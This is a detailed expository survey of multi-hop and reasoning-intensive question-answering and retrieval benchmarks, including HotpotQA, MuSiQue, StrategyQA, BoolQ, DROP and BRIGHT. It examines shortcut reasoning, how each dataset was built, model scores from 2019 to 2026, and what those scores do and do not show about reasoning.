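A model that cannot combine paragraphs can thus score well on HotpotQA, but this doesn't show whether models that can combine them do so. In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) devised a test that works on any model. They call the shortcut disconnected reasoning, in which the model handles separate parts of the evidence, none of which contains all the supporting facts, and simply merges the results.

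One example question asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. One passage dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another says that India became independent in 1947. A reader can use the year in the first passage to find the country in the second. But if no other passage gives a date for a country's independence, a model can answer "India" without using the date the Cold War started.

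For a question with two gold paragraphs, the test works like this:

1. Remove one gold paragraph and record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Restore that paragraph, remove the other and do the same.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers and score it.
4. Compare this with the model's score on the full evidence, and credit disconnected reasoning with the lower of the two.

The last step keeps the test from attributing points the model didn't score to a shortcut. A set of n gold paragraphs can be divided into two groups in 2^(n−1) − 1 ways, and the test counts a success on any one of them.

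XLNet, a strong language model of the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA. By the test's estimate, 54.4 of those points came from disconnected reasoning and only 17.5 from combining facts. An older, much simpler network got about as many points from combining facts, which suggests that most of XLNet's improvement over it came from disconnected reasoning. As a check, Trivedi and colleagues ran the test on a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time, and the test correctly classified nearly all of that model's score as disconnected reasoning.

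The 17.5 points may be too low, because a model that can answer with a paragraph missing may still use that paragraph when it is there. Trivedi and colleagues also point out that the test wrongly penalizes a model that fills in the missing fact from memory. A model that has stored the fact that the Cold War began in 1947 can connect it to India's independence and still fail the test. This was a fairly small problem for the models of 2020, but it matters a great deal for models with far more stored knowledge.

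To make the shortcut less useful, they also proposed presenting each question both with all its evidence and with a gold paragraph missing, and giving the model no credit unless it recognises which versions are incomplete. When XLNet was trained to answer by disconnected reasoning, this change lowered its F1 from 59.8 to 40.7.

### Asking about the step in between

Another check is to ask for the intermediate answer. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, split each of 1,000 HotpotQA bridge questions into two simpler ones. A program drafted the simpler questions, and annotators corrected them and discarded any original question that did not need both steps.

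One question asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. The film is *End of Days* and the year is 1999. A system answered 1999, but when asked only for the film, it chose *True Lies*, another Schwarzenegger film described in a distractor. It had probably found the year by looking for the band's name.

Three leading systems each got at least one sub-question wrong for between 49.8% and 60.4% of the full questions they answered correctly, as scored by exact match. Tang and colleagues also tried a looser matching that accepts answers largely overlapping with the reference, and their results give rates of about 38% to 49% under it.

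Even the lower rates probably exaggerate how often a system skipped a step. The second sub-question has the same answer as the full question, so a system that gets the full question right and the second sub-question wrong may just be sensitive to wording. The clearest sign of a skipped step is a wrong bridge entity followed by a right final answer, as with *True Lies*. Under the looser matching, 22% to 25% of the correctly answered questions fit this pattern.

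### How MuSiQue blocks the shortcuts

Crowdworkers wrote HotpotQA's questions, and other researchers later found shortcuts in them. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) instead assembles multi-hop questions from single-step ones and removes shortcuts during construction.

Suppose a model gets each step of a k-step question right with probability p. If the steps are independent, it completes the chain with probability p^k. Let r be the probability that it can answer the last step without the others. Skipping steps improves accuracy whenever r is greater than p^k, so in a good multi-hop question r should be below p^k. With p = 0.9 and four steps, p^k is about 0.66, so a model that can guess the last step 70% of the time does better by ignoring the first three.

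They built the questions as follows:

1. Collect single-step questions and their passages from five datasets, including SQuAD and Natural Questions. Discard any question whose answer does not stand in its passage.
2. Pair two questions when the answer to one is a name that appears in the other. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, so it can precede "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?", whose answer is Hifikepunye Pohamba.
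3. Discard the pair if trained models can largely answer the first question without its passage, or the second with Nujoma's name blanked out.
4. Link the remaining pairs into chains of two to four steps, and keep the training questions from sharing any step, answer or passage with the test questions.
5. Add distractors to make 20 paragraphs. Take them from the gold paragraphs of other single-step questions, so that they look like plausible evidence.
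6. Have crowdworkers turn each chain into one natural question, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

Only 26.5% of the questions that could come second in a pair passed the third step. The finished dataset has 24,814 questions. To compare it with HotpotQA, Trivedi and colleagues trained models on samples of the same size from each.

| Answer F1 | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
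| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 37.8 |
| Model that sees only the question | 19.6 | 4.6 |
| People | 84.5 | 78.0 |

The filters greatly reduced the one-paragraph model's score, to 32.0. Without the third step, it would have scored 59.2. With an ordinary random split into training and test questions, it would have scored 85.1, since it could have memorised many of the steps in the test questions. With distractors drawn from all of Wikipedia, it would have scored 41.7.

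The one-paragraph model scored lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA partly because MuSiQue is harder overall. A comparable model that read all 20 paragraphs scored only 42.3 on MuSiQue, and the one-paragraph model reached three quarters of that. A stricter version of the dataset pairs each question with a copy that lacks the evidence for one step, and a model gets credit only if it tells the two apart. On this version, the one-paragraph model scored 2.3 and the best model scored 34.8.

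### Is a question inferential if its answer is in the text?

Even with the shortcuts blocked, the final answer still appears in a passage, because the first step of the construction discarded every question whose answer did not. The reader learns from one passage that Pohamba succeeded Nujoma, and from another that Nujoma was Namibia's first president. Neither passage states that Pohamba succeeded the first president, so the reader has to infer it by replacing the description with Nujoma's name. This inference only helps the reader find which passage to copy the answer from. The question also spells out the steps, whereas StrategyQA leaves them for the reader to work out.

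HotpotQA's comparison questions come closer to inference in the full sense. One asks whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. Each band's paragraph lists three names, and the reader has to count both lists and compare them. The answer, "yes", is in neither paragraph. MuSiQue is much harder to answer by a shortcut, but some questions in the older HotpotQA require more inference.

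An answer may be hard to identify even when it can be copied from the text. Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (*The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, 2026) tested a RAG system that organises its documents as a network of linked facts. On 500 questions from each benchmark, the system retrieved text containing the answer for 90.8% of HotpotQA questions and 77.2% of MuSiQue questions. When the retrieved text contained the answer, the language model Llama-3.3-70B answered 81.3% of HotpotQA questions correctly but only 40.3% of MuSiQue questions.

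Zarrinkia and colleagues go too far in classing every such error as a failure of reasoning, because they searched for the answer's words, which can appear without the facts that lead to the answer. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, compared string matching with a language model acting as judge on 6,404 steps of MuSiQue questions. String matching found the step's answer in the retrieved text for 59.8% of steps, but the model judged only 49.1% answerable from that text. Better retrieval would not always supply the missing facts, since 312 of the 2,066 MuSiQue questions examined in *ConRAG* (2026) have at least one link that no document supports.

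When Zarrinkia and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B write each MuSiQue question as a database query and fill in the unknowns one at a time, its accuracy over all 500 questions rose from 35.2% to 43.8%. The retrieved text was the same, so some of its earlier errors came from how it used that text.

### The same benchmarks with newer models

Both benchmarks remain in use as tests of reasoning. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) lists them under "Knowledge-Intensive reasoning benchmarks", and *SEARL* (2026) describes HotpotQA as a test of complex reasoning. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) uses them because each hop provides a separate step to verify. Its system has to search about five million Wikipedia paragraphs, so it can't take the shortcut of finding the only one of ten paragraphs about an animal. The score then also depends on how well the system searches, which makes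 it weaker evidence about reasoning alone.

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SCOP*, asked four language models for answers and the sentences that supported them. The models named exactly the right sentences for 45% to 63% of the HotpotQA questions and 11% to 31% of the MuSiQue questions. Across these two datasets and a third from school exams, 12.8% to 22.5% of responses combined a right answer with the wrong sentences. For questions that needed only one sentence, the share was 2.3% to 4.8%.

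Xiao and colleagues interpret the mismatches as shortcuts. Some may be, but their scoring counts a response as wrong if it omits even one marked sentence, and many HotpotQA questions have marked sentences that a reader doesn't need to answer them. A model that omits one of these has arguably still read the passage well.

They had also tried to exclude questions that models could answer from memory, which removed more than 90% of their 37,023 candidates. That figure covers several datasets and probably overstates how many questions the models could answer this way. For questions whose answer was a span, they gave two models the right answer, asked whether it was correct, and kept the question only if both answered no. A model that tends to agree would cause questions to be removed even when it could not have produced the answers itself.

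In the most direct recent test, *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) removed the evidence for one step of a question and checked whether the model could still answer. It tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, each only on questions the model had answered correctly with all the evidence. Removing the evidence for a step prevented a correct answer in only 16.6% of cases on HotpotQA and 27.4% on MuSiQue. Removing a similar amount of irrelevant text hardly changed accuracy.

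The low figure for MuSiQue is surprising, given the effort to make every step necessary. But the models used for filtering in 2021 had much less stored knowledge than current ones. A current model may well know that Nujoma was Namibia's first president. If the passage stating this is removed, the model can recall the fact and use the other passage to find his successor. This makes the benchmark a weaker test of reading, though the model still has to combine two facts.

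Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions to stop models from answering from memory or through shortcuts. They replaced the people and things in each question with invented ones and added a complete false trail for each step. In their example, a man's son and nephew each wrote a manuscript, and the two are now in different museums. The question asks about the son's, so looking for any manuscript in a museum no longer works. Removing a step now prevented a correct answer in 94.4% of cases.

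When they had all the evidence, the three models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly, compared with an average of 87.4% on the originals. About two thirds of their wrong answers were the ones at the end of a false trail. So these models can usually follow a chain of facts when a question requires it, although the original questions rarely did.

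## StrategyQA: the evidence answers the steps, not the question

A model can copy MuSiQue's answers from the text, but it cannot copy many of the answers in BoolQ and DROP, two benchmarks from 2019. StrategyQA, from 2021, goes further because its evidence answers only the intermediate steps of a question. The model has to work out what those steps are and infer the final answer from their answers.

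### BoolQ and DROP

For *BoolQ*, Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) collected 16,000 yes/no questions. They took Google searches that began with words such as "is" or "did" and paired each with a Wikipedia paragraph, following the procedure for Natural Questions.

Since the answer is always "yes" or "no", copying a phrase from the paragraph doesn't help. The paragraph may still come very close to stating the answer. Clark and colleagues found that spotting a paraphrase was enough for 38.7% of the questions, as when the question is whether Tim Brown is in the Hall of Fame and the paragraph reports his induction in 2015. Other questions take more work:

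- One asks whether *Designated Survivor* was filmed in the White House. The paragraph says that filming takes place in Toronto, and the reader has to know that the White House is somewhere else.
- Another asks whether the sea snake is the most venomous snake. The paragraph gives that title to the inland taipan.
- A third asks whether Bonnie Blair's daughter made the Olympic team. The paragraph mentions only that she skated in the trials, and it would surely have mentioned a place on the team.

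Clark and colleagues suggest that people ask directly for simple facts ("When was Obama born?") and use yes/no questions for more complicated matters. They also note that texts rarely say what is not the case, so a reader can usually answer "no" only by seeing that one statement rules out another.

Always answering "yes" on BoolQ would be right about 62% of the time. The best model scored 80.4%, and the annotators agreed with the researchers' own answers on 90% of a sample of 110 questions. Training a model first on natural language inference helped more than training it first on extractive question answering, which is some evidence that BoolQ tests a different skill from finding a span.

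DROP's answers are more varied. Dua and colleagues had crowdworkers write 96,567 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, many of them summaries of American football games, and accepted a question only if BiDAF got it wrong. One paragraph lists the ethnic groups of Skopje, including 338,358 Macedonians, 14,298 Serbs, 8,595 Turks, 7,585 Bosniaks and 2,557 Vlachs. The question asks how many ethnicities had fewer than 10,000 people. The reader has to find the list, compare each figure with 10,000 and count the groups below it, which are the Turks, Bosniaks and Vlachs. The paragraph doesn't give the total, 3, and the best model Dua and colleagues built answered 2.

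About 62% of the answers in DROP's development set are numbers, and about 36% are spans of text. Finding the right span can also take some inference. One question asks which kicker kicked the most field goals, and the paragraph describes one by Matt Prater and three by John Kasay, so the reader has to count before copying a name. At least a fifth of the training questions have a numerical answer that appears in the passage, since about 66% of the training answers are numbers but only 45% of the questions have no matching span. Some of these matches may be coincidental, as when the answer is a count of 3 and the passage contains an unrelated 3.

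BERT had an F1 of 70.1 on single-span answers and 14.8 on numbers. It could only return text from the paragraph, so it couldn't give a total that wasn't there. Dua and colleagues' own model could also count up to nine and add or subtract numbers from the text, and its F1 on numbers was 44.2. Much of BERT's deficit on numbers therefore came from the form of its output, which makes its two scores poor estimates of the two accuracies in the inflation formula.

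DROP limits how much guessing and memory can help, at least for the models of 2019. A model that saw only the question had an F1 of 8.6, compared with 96.4 for people. Small differences between high scores mean less, because some reference answers are wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports label errors in fifteen benchmarks, including DROP.

### Did Aristotle use a laptop?

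Questions in HotpotQA and DROP usually spell out what the reader has to do. "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" does the same, since it names both facts to look up and how to compare them. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) built StrategyQA from questions that leave the steps out, as in the paper's title, *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* Answering that question takes the same two facts, but the reader first has to think of comparing dates. As a rule of thumb, they call a question implicit if describing the steps requires content words that are not in the question.

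Each question comes with a breakdown into steps. For the question about Aristotle, the steps are to find when he lived, find when the laptop was invented, and compare the two dates. The first two are retrieval steps, and annotators found Wikipedia paragraphs that contain their answers. The third is an operation on those answers and has no paragraph of its own. The paragraphs support the answer to the full question but don't state whether Aristotle used a laptop. Mozafari and colleagues describe StrategyQA as assuming that passages contain the answer, which is true of the retrieval steps but not of the full question.

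Later steps can depend on the answers to earlier ones. To decide whether a microwave can melt a Toyota Prius battery, the reader must find out what kind of battery the car uses, what the battery is made of, what temperature that material melts at, and whether a microwave gets that hot. A paragraph about the material's melting point need not mention cars or microwaves, so a search for the question's words would probably miss it.

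The benchmark has 2,780 questions, averaging 2.9 steps and 2.3 evidence paragraphs each. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 of the questions and judged 81% to be both implicit and multi-step.

### Filtering the questions and checking the evidence

Geva and colleagues did not show the question writers any paragraphs, so that the questions would not borrow wording from the evidence. Each writer received the title of a Wikipedia article, such as "silk", with a short description and a required answer of yes or no. The writer then composed a question with that answer and listed the facts behind it. Another worker broke the question into steps, and three more each searched Wikipedia for the evidence.

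Two groups of language models tried to answer each new question. The first group had five fixed models, and the researchers rejected a question if at least four of them answered it correctly. The second had three models, and the researchers also rejected a question if all three answered it correctly. They retrained these three models after every thousand questions so that writers could not keep using a pattern the models had learned. This screening removed 3,305 questions, more than the benchmark contains.

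The yes/no format makes such a filter unreliable. If five models guess at random, at least four of them are right about 19% of the time, and three models guessing at random are all right 12.5% of the time. If all eight guessed independently, about 29% of questions would fail the filter by luck. The real solvers were not independent, since the two groups included versions of the same models, but the filter probably still removed some good questions and kept some easy ones that the models happened to get wrong.

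For 100 questions, the researchers also read the paragraphs that one worker had matched to the steps, and found them sufficient for 79. Of the other 21, they thought the worker had probably missed evidence in Wikipedia for 12, and that Wikipedia probably lacked the evidence for 9. In a separate check, workers answered every step using only the matched paragraphs and reached the right final answer in 82 of 100 cases. In 6 more, another worker's paragraphs made up for a matching error.

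StrategyQA's gold paragraphs are incomplete for between an eighth and a fifth of the questions, depending on whether one combines several annotators' work. A model that answers wrongly when given these paragraphs may have reasoned badly or may have lacked a fact.

### The results of 2021

Geva and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, first on DROP, BoolQ and 50,000 short commonsense questions, and then on StrategyQA. The table gives its average accuracy over seven runs on the 490 test questions.

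| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always answers "no") | 53.9% |
| The question | 63.6% |
| The question and retrieved passages | 63.6% |
| The question and the gold paragraphs | 70.7% |
| The gold steps and the gold paragraphs | 72.0% |
| People who could search Wikipedia (100 questions) | 87% |

Retrieved passages did not improve accuracy, most likely because they were poor. The first ten results from the retriever, BM25, included only 17.4% of the gold paragraphs. The model could also read no more than 512 tokens, probably fewer than ten paragraphs contain. Searching with the gold steps instead of the question raised the share of gold paragraphs to 28.2%, but accuracy was 62.0%. These shares somewhat understate how much useful evidence the retriever found, because several paragraphs can supply the same fact, and annotators working on the same step often chose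 different ones.

Gold paragraphs added 7.1 points, or about 35 questions. Geva and colleagues conclude that good retrieval lets the model "effectively reason over the given paragraphs". That conclusion is generous, since the model scored only 17 points above one that always answers "no". The filter may also account for part of the gain. The solvers used for filtering received either the question alone or the question with retrieved passages, never the gold paragraphs. They therefore removed questions that similar models could answer from memory, which lowers the score without passages but may lower the score with gold paragraphs by less.

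The further gain from the gold steps was 1.3 points, about six questions, and scores varied by about a point between runs. In that experiment, a separate model answered the earlier steps and the researchers inserted its answers into the last step, so the final model mostly had to perform an operation such as comparing two dates. Accuracy was 65.2% without the inserted answers, so they clearly mattered, but even with them the system got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. The final score does not show whether an error came from a wrong fact or from the comparison.

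The human score comes from the researchers themselves, who could look at the steps. They made 1.25 searches per question on average, although a question has 2.3 evidence paragraphs, so they too relied partly on what they already knew. Most of their mistakes came from failing to find evidence.

### How guessing affects a yes/no score

Suppose a model can work out the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with accuracy g. Then:

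score = k + (1 − k) × g

k = (score − g) / (1 − g)

If g is 0.539, the accuracy of always answering "no", then k is 21% for RoBERTa without passages, 36% with gold paragraphs and 72% for people. On this scale, the gold paragraphs add 15 points instead of 7. The correction is rough because a model's guesses may be more or less accurate than always answering "no", but it shows how much yes/no accuracy understates the differences.

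A model can also get a question right after getting a step wrong. If it places Aristotle in the sixteenth century, or dates the laptop to the 1950s, comparing the dates still gives "no". In a MuSiQue question, by contrast, choosing the wrong person at the first step usually leads to the wrong name at the end. So in StrategyQA, a correct answer is weaker evidence than in MuSiQue that each step was correct.

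Models also do not guess evenly between "yes" and "no". Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, tested four models from 2024 on seven datasets, including StrategyQA and BoolQ. They first sorted the questions by whether the model knew the answer, had it wrong or chose "I don't know". They then asked each question in two forms, as a yes/no question and as a choice between two statements that mean the same as "yes" and "no". If the model prefers the negative answer more strongly in the yes/no form, it is reacting partly to the word "no" itself.

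The bias towards "no" was greatest where the model lacked the knowledge, appearing there in about 86% of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Adding the relevant evidence reduced the bias on average, while asking the model to reason step by step usually increased it. A model that answers "no" whenever it is unsure gets the Aristotle question right without knowing anything about him. This habit slightly raises its score on the StrategyQA test set, where 53.9% of the answers are "no", but would lower it on BoolQ, where most answers are "yes".

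### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Current models do nearly as well without passages as people did with Wikipedia. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, needed to know which questions a model could answer unaided, because they were studying when models ask for help. They asked StrategyQA questions without evidence and obtained these scores:

| Model | Accuracy without passages |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.7% |
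| Gemma4-31B | 83.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.7% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 61.7% |

The scores for DeepSeek and MiniMax come from about 250 questions each, so sampling error alone could move them by four or five points, and neither is clearly below the human 87%. The other models answered about 1,000 questions each, more than twice the size of the test set, so many of those questions must come from the training set. The training questions and their answers have been public since 2021, and the models may have seen some of them during training.

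When Saxena and Upadhyay offered Qwen3-32B a search tool, it chose to search for about 80% of the questions, and it could answer nearly the same share without searching. For at least 60% of all the questions, then, it chose to search even though it could answer without doing so. A model's decision to search is therefore poor evidence that it needs to. Saxena and Upadhyay recorded the decisions but didn't run the searches, so they have no scores with evidence to compare with the scores without it.

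Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination*, did make that comparison, with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On 500 StrategyQA questions, the model scored 63.2% from stored knowledge and 62.6% with passages retrieved from Wikipedia, a difference of three questions. On Natural Questions, the same kind of retrieval raised exact match from 17.4% to 38.2%. Their best system, in which copies of the model debated what to search for and how to answer, reached 69.2% on StrategyQA, but a debate without retrieval reached 66.2%. Two of the other retrieval systems they tested scored 0.0% and 0.4%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so those two systems were almost certainly not answering with a plain "yes" or "no".

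*DioR* (2025) reports the same pattern for an older model, LLaMA2-7B, which scored 65.9% without retrieval, level with the best retrieval method. All these comparisons depend on the passages a retriever found, and Geva and colleagues' result with gold paragraphs shows that better passages can help where retrieved ones do not.

Even perfect evidence, though, could not add much to the scores of the strongest current models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed about 15% of the questions without passages, and some of those probably have no clear answer. When Geva and colleagues checked 100 of the benchmark's answers, they disagreed with 2 and found another 4 ambiguous or impossible to settle. A model that ignored its passages could score almost as well as one that read them carefully, so the overall score can no longer show whether a model reasons from the passages.

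A model that scores high without passages may still have reasoned. It may have inferred the answer by remembering when Aristotle lived and when the laptop appeared, then comparing the dates. It may also have seen the question, now a well-known example, and simply recalled the answer. Both routes produce "no", so researchers use the benchmark for different purposes. Hu and colleagues list it under commonsense reasoning, while *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) uses StrategyQA questions without passages to test what a model has stored.

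The annotated steps are more useful than the yes/no answers for testing whether a model uses the evidence. A researcher can ask a model each retrieval step separately, without passages, and select the questions where it lacks at least one fact. If adding the paragraph with the missing fact then corrects the final answer, and adding an irrelevant paragraph does not, the model has probably used the evidence. This would work only for facts the model doesn't already know, so fewer questions are usable with each new generation of models.

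## BRIGHT: documents that help to work out an answer

The paragraphs needed to answer a StrategyQA question often share few words with it, which makes them hard to find. *BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around this difficulty. Its 1,384 questions test whether a retriever can find documents that would help someone work out an answer. The main metric is nDCG@10.

### What counts as relevant

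More than half of the questions, 749, come from seven sites of Stack Exchange, a network where people answer one another's questions on subjects such as biology, economics and robotics. An annotator looked for posts with an answer that linked to other web pages and had either been accepted by the asker or received more than five votes. From those pages, the annotator picked out passages that would help a reader reason through the question. Two doctoral students in the subject checked each choice, and a passage counted as relevant only if all three agreed. The annotator also used Google to find pages on the same topic that did not help, and added them to the collection as distractors.

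Another 254 questions are about programming. In 112 of them, the task is to write a short program in Pony, a rarely used language, and the relevant documents are the parts of the Pony manual that explain the necessary syntax. The other 142 are exercises from the practice site LeetCode. For these, the relevant documents are solved exercises that LeetCode lists as similar. They usually use the same algorithm or the same way of organising the data.

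The remaining 381 are mostly mathematics problems. A document is relevant if it solves a different problem with the same theorem or technique or, for 76 of the questions, if it states the theorem. The wording of many original problems revealed the theorem, so Su and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite them as everyday situations, turning one differential equation into a question about the height of a plant, and then checked the results by hand.

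Su and colleagues expect BRIGHT's answers to be "unlikely to be found as a substring in documents", so BRIGHT is a poor fit for Mozafari and colleagues' description of it as assuming that passages contain the answer. In one problem, Mary is baking ten cookies in three shapes with as much variety as possible, and the task is to find how many cookies the most common shape must have. One gold document proves that a circle of a certain size can always cover at least 3 of 19 points in a square. Both problems use the pigeonhole principle, by which some group must be large if many items go into few groups. Ten cookies in three shapes must include at least 4 of one shape, so a reader that copied the document's answer would be wrong. BM25 ranked a problem about a woman baking butter cookies and biscuits higher than the gold document, although that problem takes only addition and subtraction.

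But Su and colleagues don't report how often a document states the answer, and some documents come close to stating it. One person asks whether reusing the water that drains from plant pots has any drawback. The gold passage advises emptying the saucer because the soil would otherwise reabsorb the salts that the water has washed out, so the reader only has to apply this advice to the question.

### From a sprouting log to a page on plant cells

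A biology question shows the inference more clearly. Someone cuts trees into logs in winter and finds that the logs sprout normal stems and leaves, which last all summer. How can a trunk grow after being cut? The gold document is an encyclopedia-style page on the meristem, a type of plant tissue. The link between them takes several steps:

1. The log is growing, so some of its cells must still be alive and dividing.
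2. The new growth includes stems and leaves, so these cells must be able to turn into other kinds of tissue.
3. In plants, the tissue with both abilities is the meristem.

According to the page, meristem cells can divide and develop into all the other tissues of a plant, and a cutting that contains a growing tip can become a complete new plant. The quoted text does not mention logs, so the reader has to infer that a log keeps some of this tissue. One of the distractors is a guide to cutting firewood, which repeatedly mentions trees, logs and branches but doesn't explain why they would sprout.

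Most of the inference has to happen before the retriever finds the page. It needs something equivalent to all three steps to rank the meristem page above the firewood guide. Once a reader has the page, the text supplies much of the second and third steps.

### The results of 2024

In May 2024, SFR-Embedding-Mistral led a public ranking of retrievers with an average nDCG@10 of 59.0 out of 100 on BEIR, a set of ordinary retrieval tasks that includes Natural Questions and HotpotQA. On BRIGHT it scored 18.3. BM25, which matches words, fell from 41.6 to 14.5, so the newer retriever's lead shrank from 17.4 points to 3.8. The need for inference is probably not the only cause of the lower scores, because BRIGHT's questions are also technical and often long, averaging 819 tokens in robotics.

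The best of the thirteen retrievers scored 22.5. The paper's text gives 24.3, but the scores in its table average 22.5, and Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026) also got 22.5 when they reran the benchmark in *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*

Su and colleagues then had language models write out their reasoning before the search. The prompt told the model to identify the essential problem, think through what a relevant document should contain, and draft an answer. The retriever searched with this text instead of the question. When GPT-4 wrote the reasoning, BM25's score rose from 14.5 to 27.0, ahead of every other retriever in the comparison. (The abstract puts the largest gain at 12.2 points, slightly less than the 12.5 these figures imply.) BM25's score rose from 18.9 to 53.6 in biology but fell from 24.4 to 19.3 on LeetCode.

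This gain may come as much from memory as from reasoning. If GPT-4 can already explain why logs sprout, its draft will probably contain the word "meristem", which BM25 can use to find the page. The method is weaker when the model can't already answer the question. Gupta, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-guided Hierarchical Search for End-to-end Reasoning Intensive Retrieval* that such a model ends up searching the collection with variations of the answer it would have given anyway.

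Su and colleagues tested whether familiarity with the documents helps a retriever. They trained GritLM further on BRIGHT's Stack Exchange documents, but it got no better at recognising which questions the documents were useful for. Its average score on the Stack Exchange questions barely changed, from 20.5 to 20.4. The test did not measure GPT-4's knowledge of the answers.

Reranking made the results worse when the reranker was MiniLM, which was trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search-engine questions and passages. BM25 alone scored 14.3. The score fell to 13.1 when MiniLM reordered BM25's first ten results, and to 8.3 when it reordered the first hundred. With GPT-4 as the reranker, the score rose to 17.4 and 17.0 respectively. MiniLM had probably learned to favour passages that closely resemble the question, and a longer list contained more similar but unhelpful passages that it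 could move into the top ten.

### Did the documents improve the answers?

Su and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the Stack Exchange questions. The same model then graded each answer from 0 to 100 by how much of a reference answer it covered. The average score was 77.7 with no documents, 79.6 with documents from the best retriever and 81.8 with the gold documents.

Even perfect retrieval added only 4.1 points out of a possible 22.3, most likely because the model could already produce most of the reference answers' content without it. The gain varied by subject, from 1.8 points in robotics to 7.9 in psychology.

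A model that grades its own answers may score them too high, but it would probably do so with or without documents, so this probably affects the level of the scores more than the difference that documents make. The source of the gold documents is a bigger problem for that difference, because they are pages that the Stack Exchange answers link to. If the reference answers come from the same posts, a model that repeats material from those pages will cover more of the reference, whether or not it has inferred anything. The printed grading prompt also has the model's answer where the question should be, though this may be a misprint.

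For the mathematics problems, Su and colleagues added a useful control, a document chosen at random. GPT-4o answered each set five times, with these average scores:

| Problems and documents | No document | Random document | Gold document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten problems, with solved examples | 76.3 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| Rewritten problems, with theorem statements | 82.1 | 85.0 | 89.7 |
| Competition problems, with solved examples | 36.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 |

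In the second row, the gold document added 7.6 points and a random one added 2.9. The 2.9 may be chance, because that set has only 76 problems and its scores varied by a few points between runs. On the competition problems, a worked example of the right technique helped no more than a random document. The Stack Exchange experiment didn't test random documents, so some of its 4.1 points might have come from adding any document.

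BRIGHT is therefore chiefly a test of finding evidence. The main score would be the same even if the model answering from the documents misunderstood all of them. When Su and colleagues did measure answers, supplying the right documents changed them only a little. A high score on BRIGHT is good evidence that a system can work out what would be useful to read, but it provides very little evidence about whether a model can draw the right conclusion from it.

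### Retrievers trained for reasoning

Since 2024, several groups have trained retrievers for this kind of relevance. Much of the work is choosing distractors for the training data. Wei and colleagues describe how two of these retrievers, ReasonIR and DIVER, are trained on distractors that resemble the question but do not help to answer it, chosen with guidance from a language model's explanations. Because this method judges a passage by whether it is useful, it should be less likely to penalise inferential evidence than DPR's training, which checks whether the passage contains the answer's words.

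The table shows scores on BRIGHT. The first column is for retrievers searching by themselves. Its figures come from Abdallah and colleagues, except the one for BGE-Reasoner, which comes from *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The second column, from Gupta and colleagues, is for complete systems, most of which also rewrite the question and rerank the results.

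| System | Retriever alone | Complete system |
|---|---|---|
| Best retriever of 2024 | 22.5 | |
| ReasonIR | 24.1 | 37.3 |
| DIVER | 29.4 | 46.8 |
| BGE-Reasoner | 33.8 | 46.4 |
| LATTICE | | 46.7 |
| LATTICE++ | | 49.1 |

The gap within a row is large, but it is only a rough guide to what the extra parts contribute, because the two columns use different versions of some systems. Specialised training raised the best score for a retriever alone by about 11 points, and the additional steps added about as much or more. A score of 46 for a complete system therefore partly measures the language models that rewrite and rerank.

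Those steps do not always help. Abdallah and colleagues found that written-out reasoning added less for the strongest retrievers and could lower scores in mathematics and programming. In *QReason*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested rerankers on a list from ReasonIR that scored 30.7. RankT5, an older reranker that does not write out reasoning, lowered the score to 16.8, much as MiniLM had done in 2024. ReasonRank, which does, raised it to 36.5. They also found that rewriting a question can help the retriever but hurt the reranker. With GPT-4's rewrites, one reranker based on Qwen3 dropped from 34.5 to 31.9. They suggest that rerankers are more sensitive than retrievers to the added material in a rewrite.

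Wei and colleagues add that specialised retrievers often do worse than strong general-purpose ones on ordinary searches. A system that does well on BRIGHT is therefore not necessarily a better search engine.

### Letting a language model search the collection

LATTICE, the system that Gupta and colleagues built, has no separate retriever. Before any questions arrive, a language model reads short summaries of the documents and divides them into topics. It then divides each topic again until every group is small, which gives a tree with the documents at the ends of its branches. To search, a model starts at the top, scores the branches for relevance to the question and opens the most promising ones, two at a time for twenty rounds. The order depends on each branch's own score and on the branch above it:

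priority = 0.5 × (priority of the branch above) + 0.5 × (the branch's own score)

If a branch scores 0.8 and sits under a branch with priority 0.6, its priority is 0.7. This keeps a single high score from sending the search into an otherwise unpromising part of the tree.

The scores need correction because a language model rates the same branch differently depending on what else is in the comparison. LATTICE therefore adds some strong candidates from elsewhere to each comparison and uses them to put the scores on a common scale. When Gupta and colleagues removed the reference documents from these comparisons, the biology score fell from 69.5 to 46.9.

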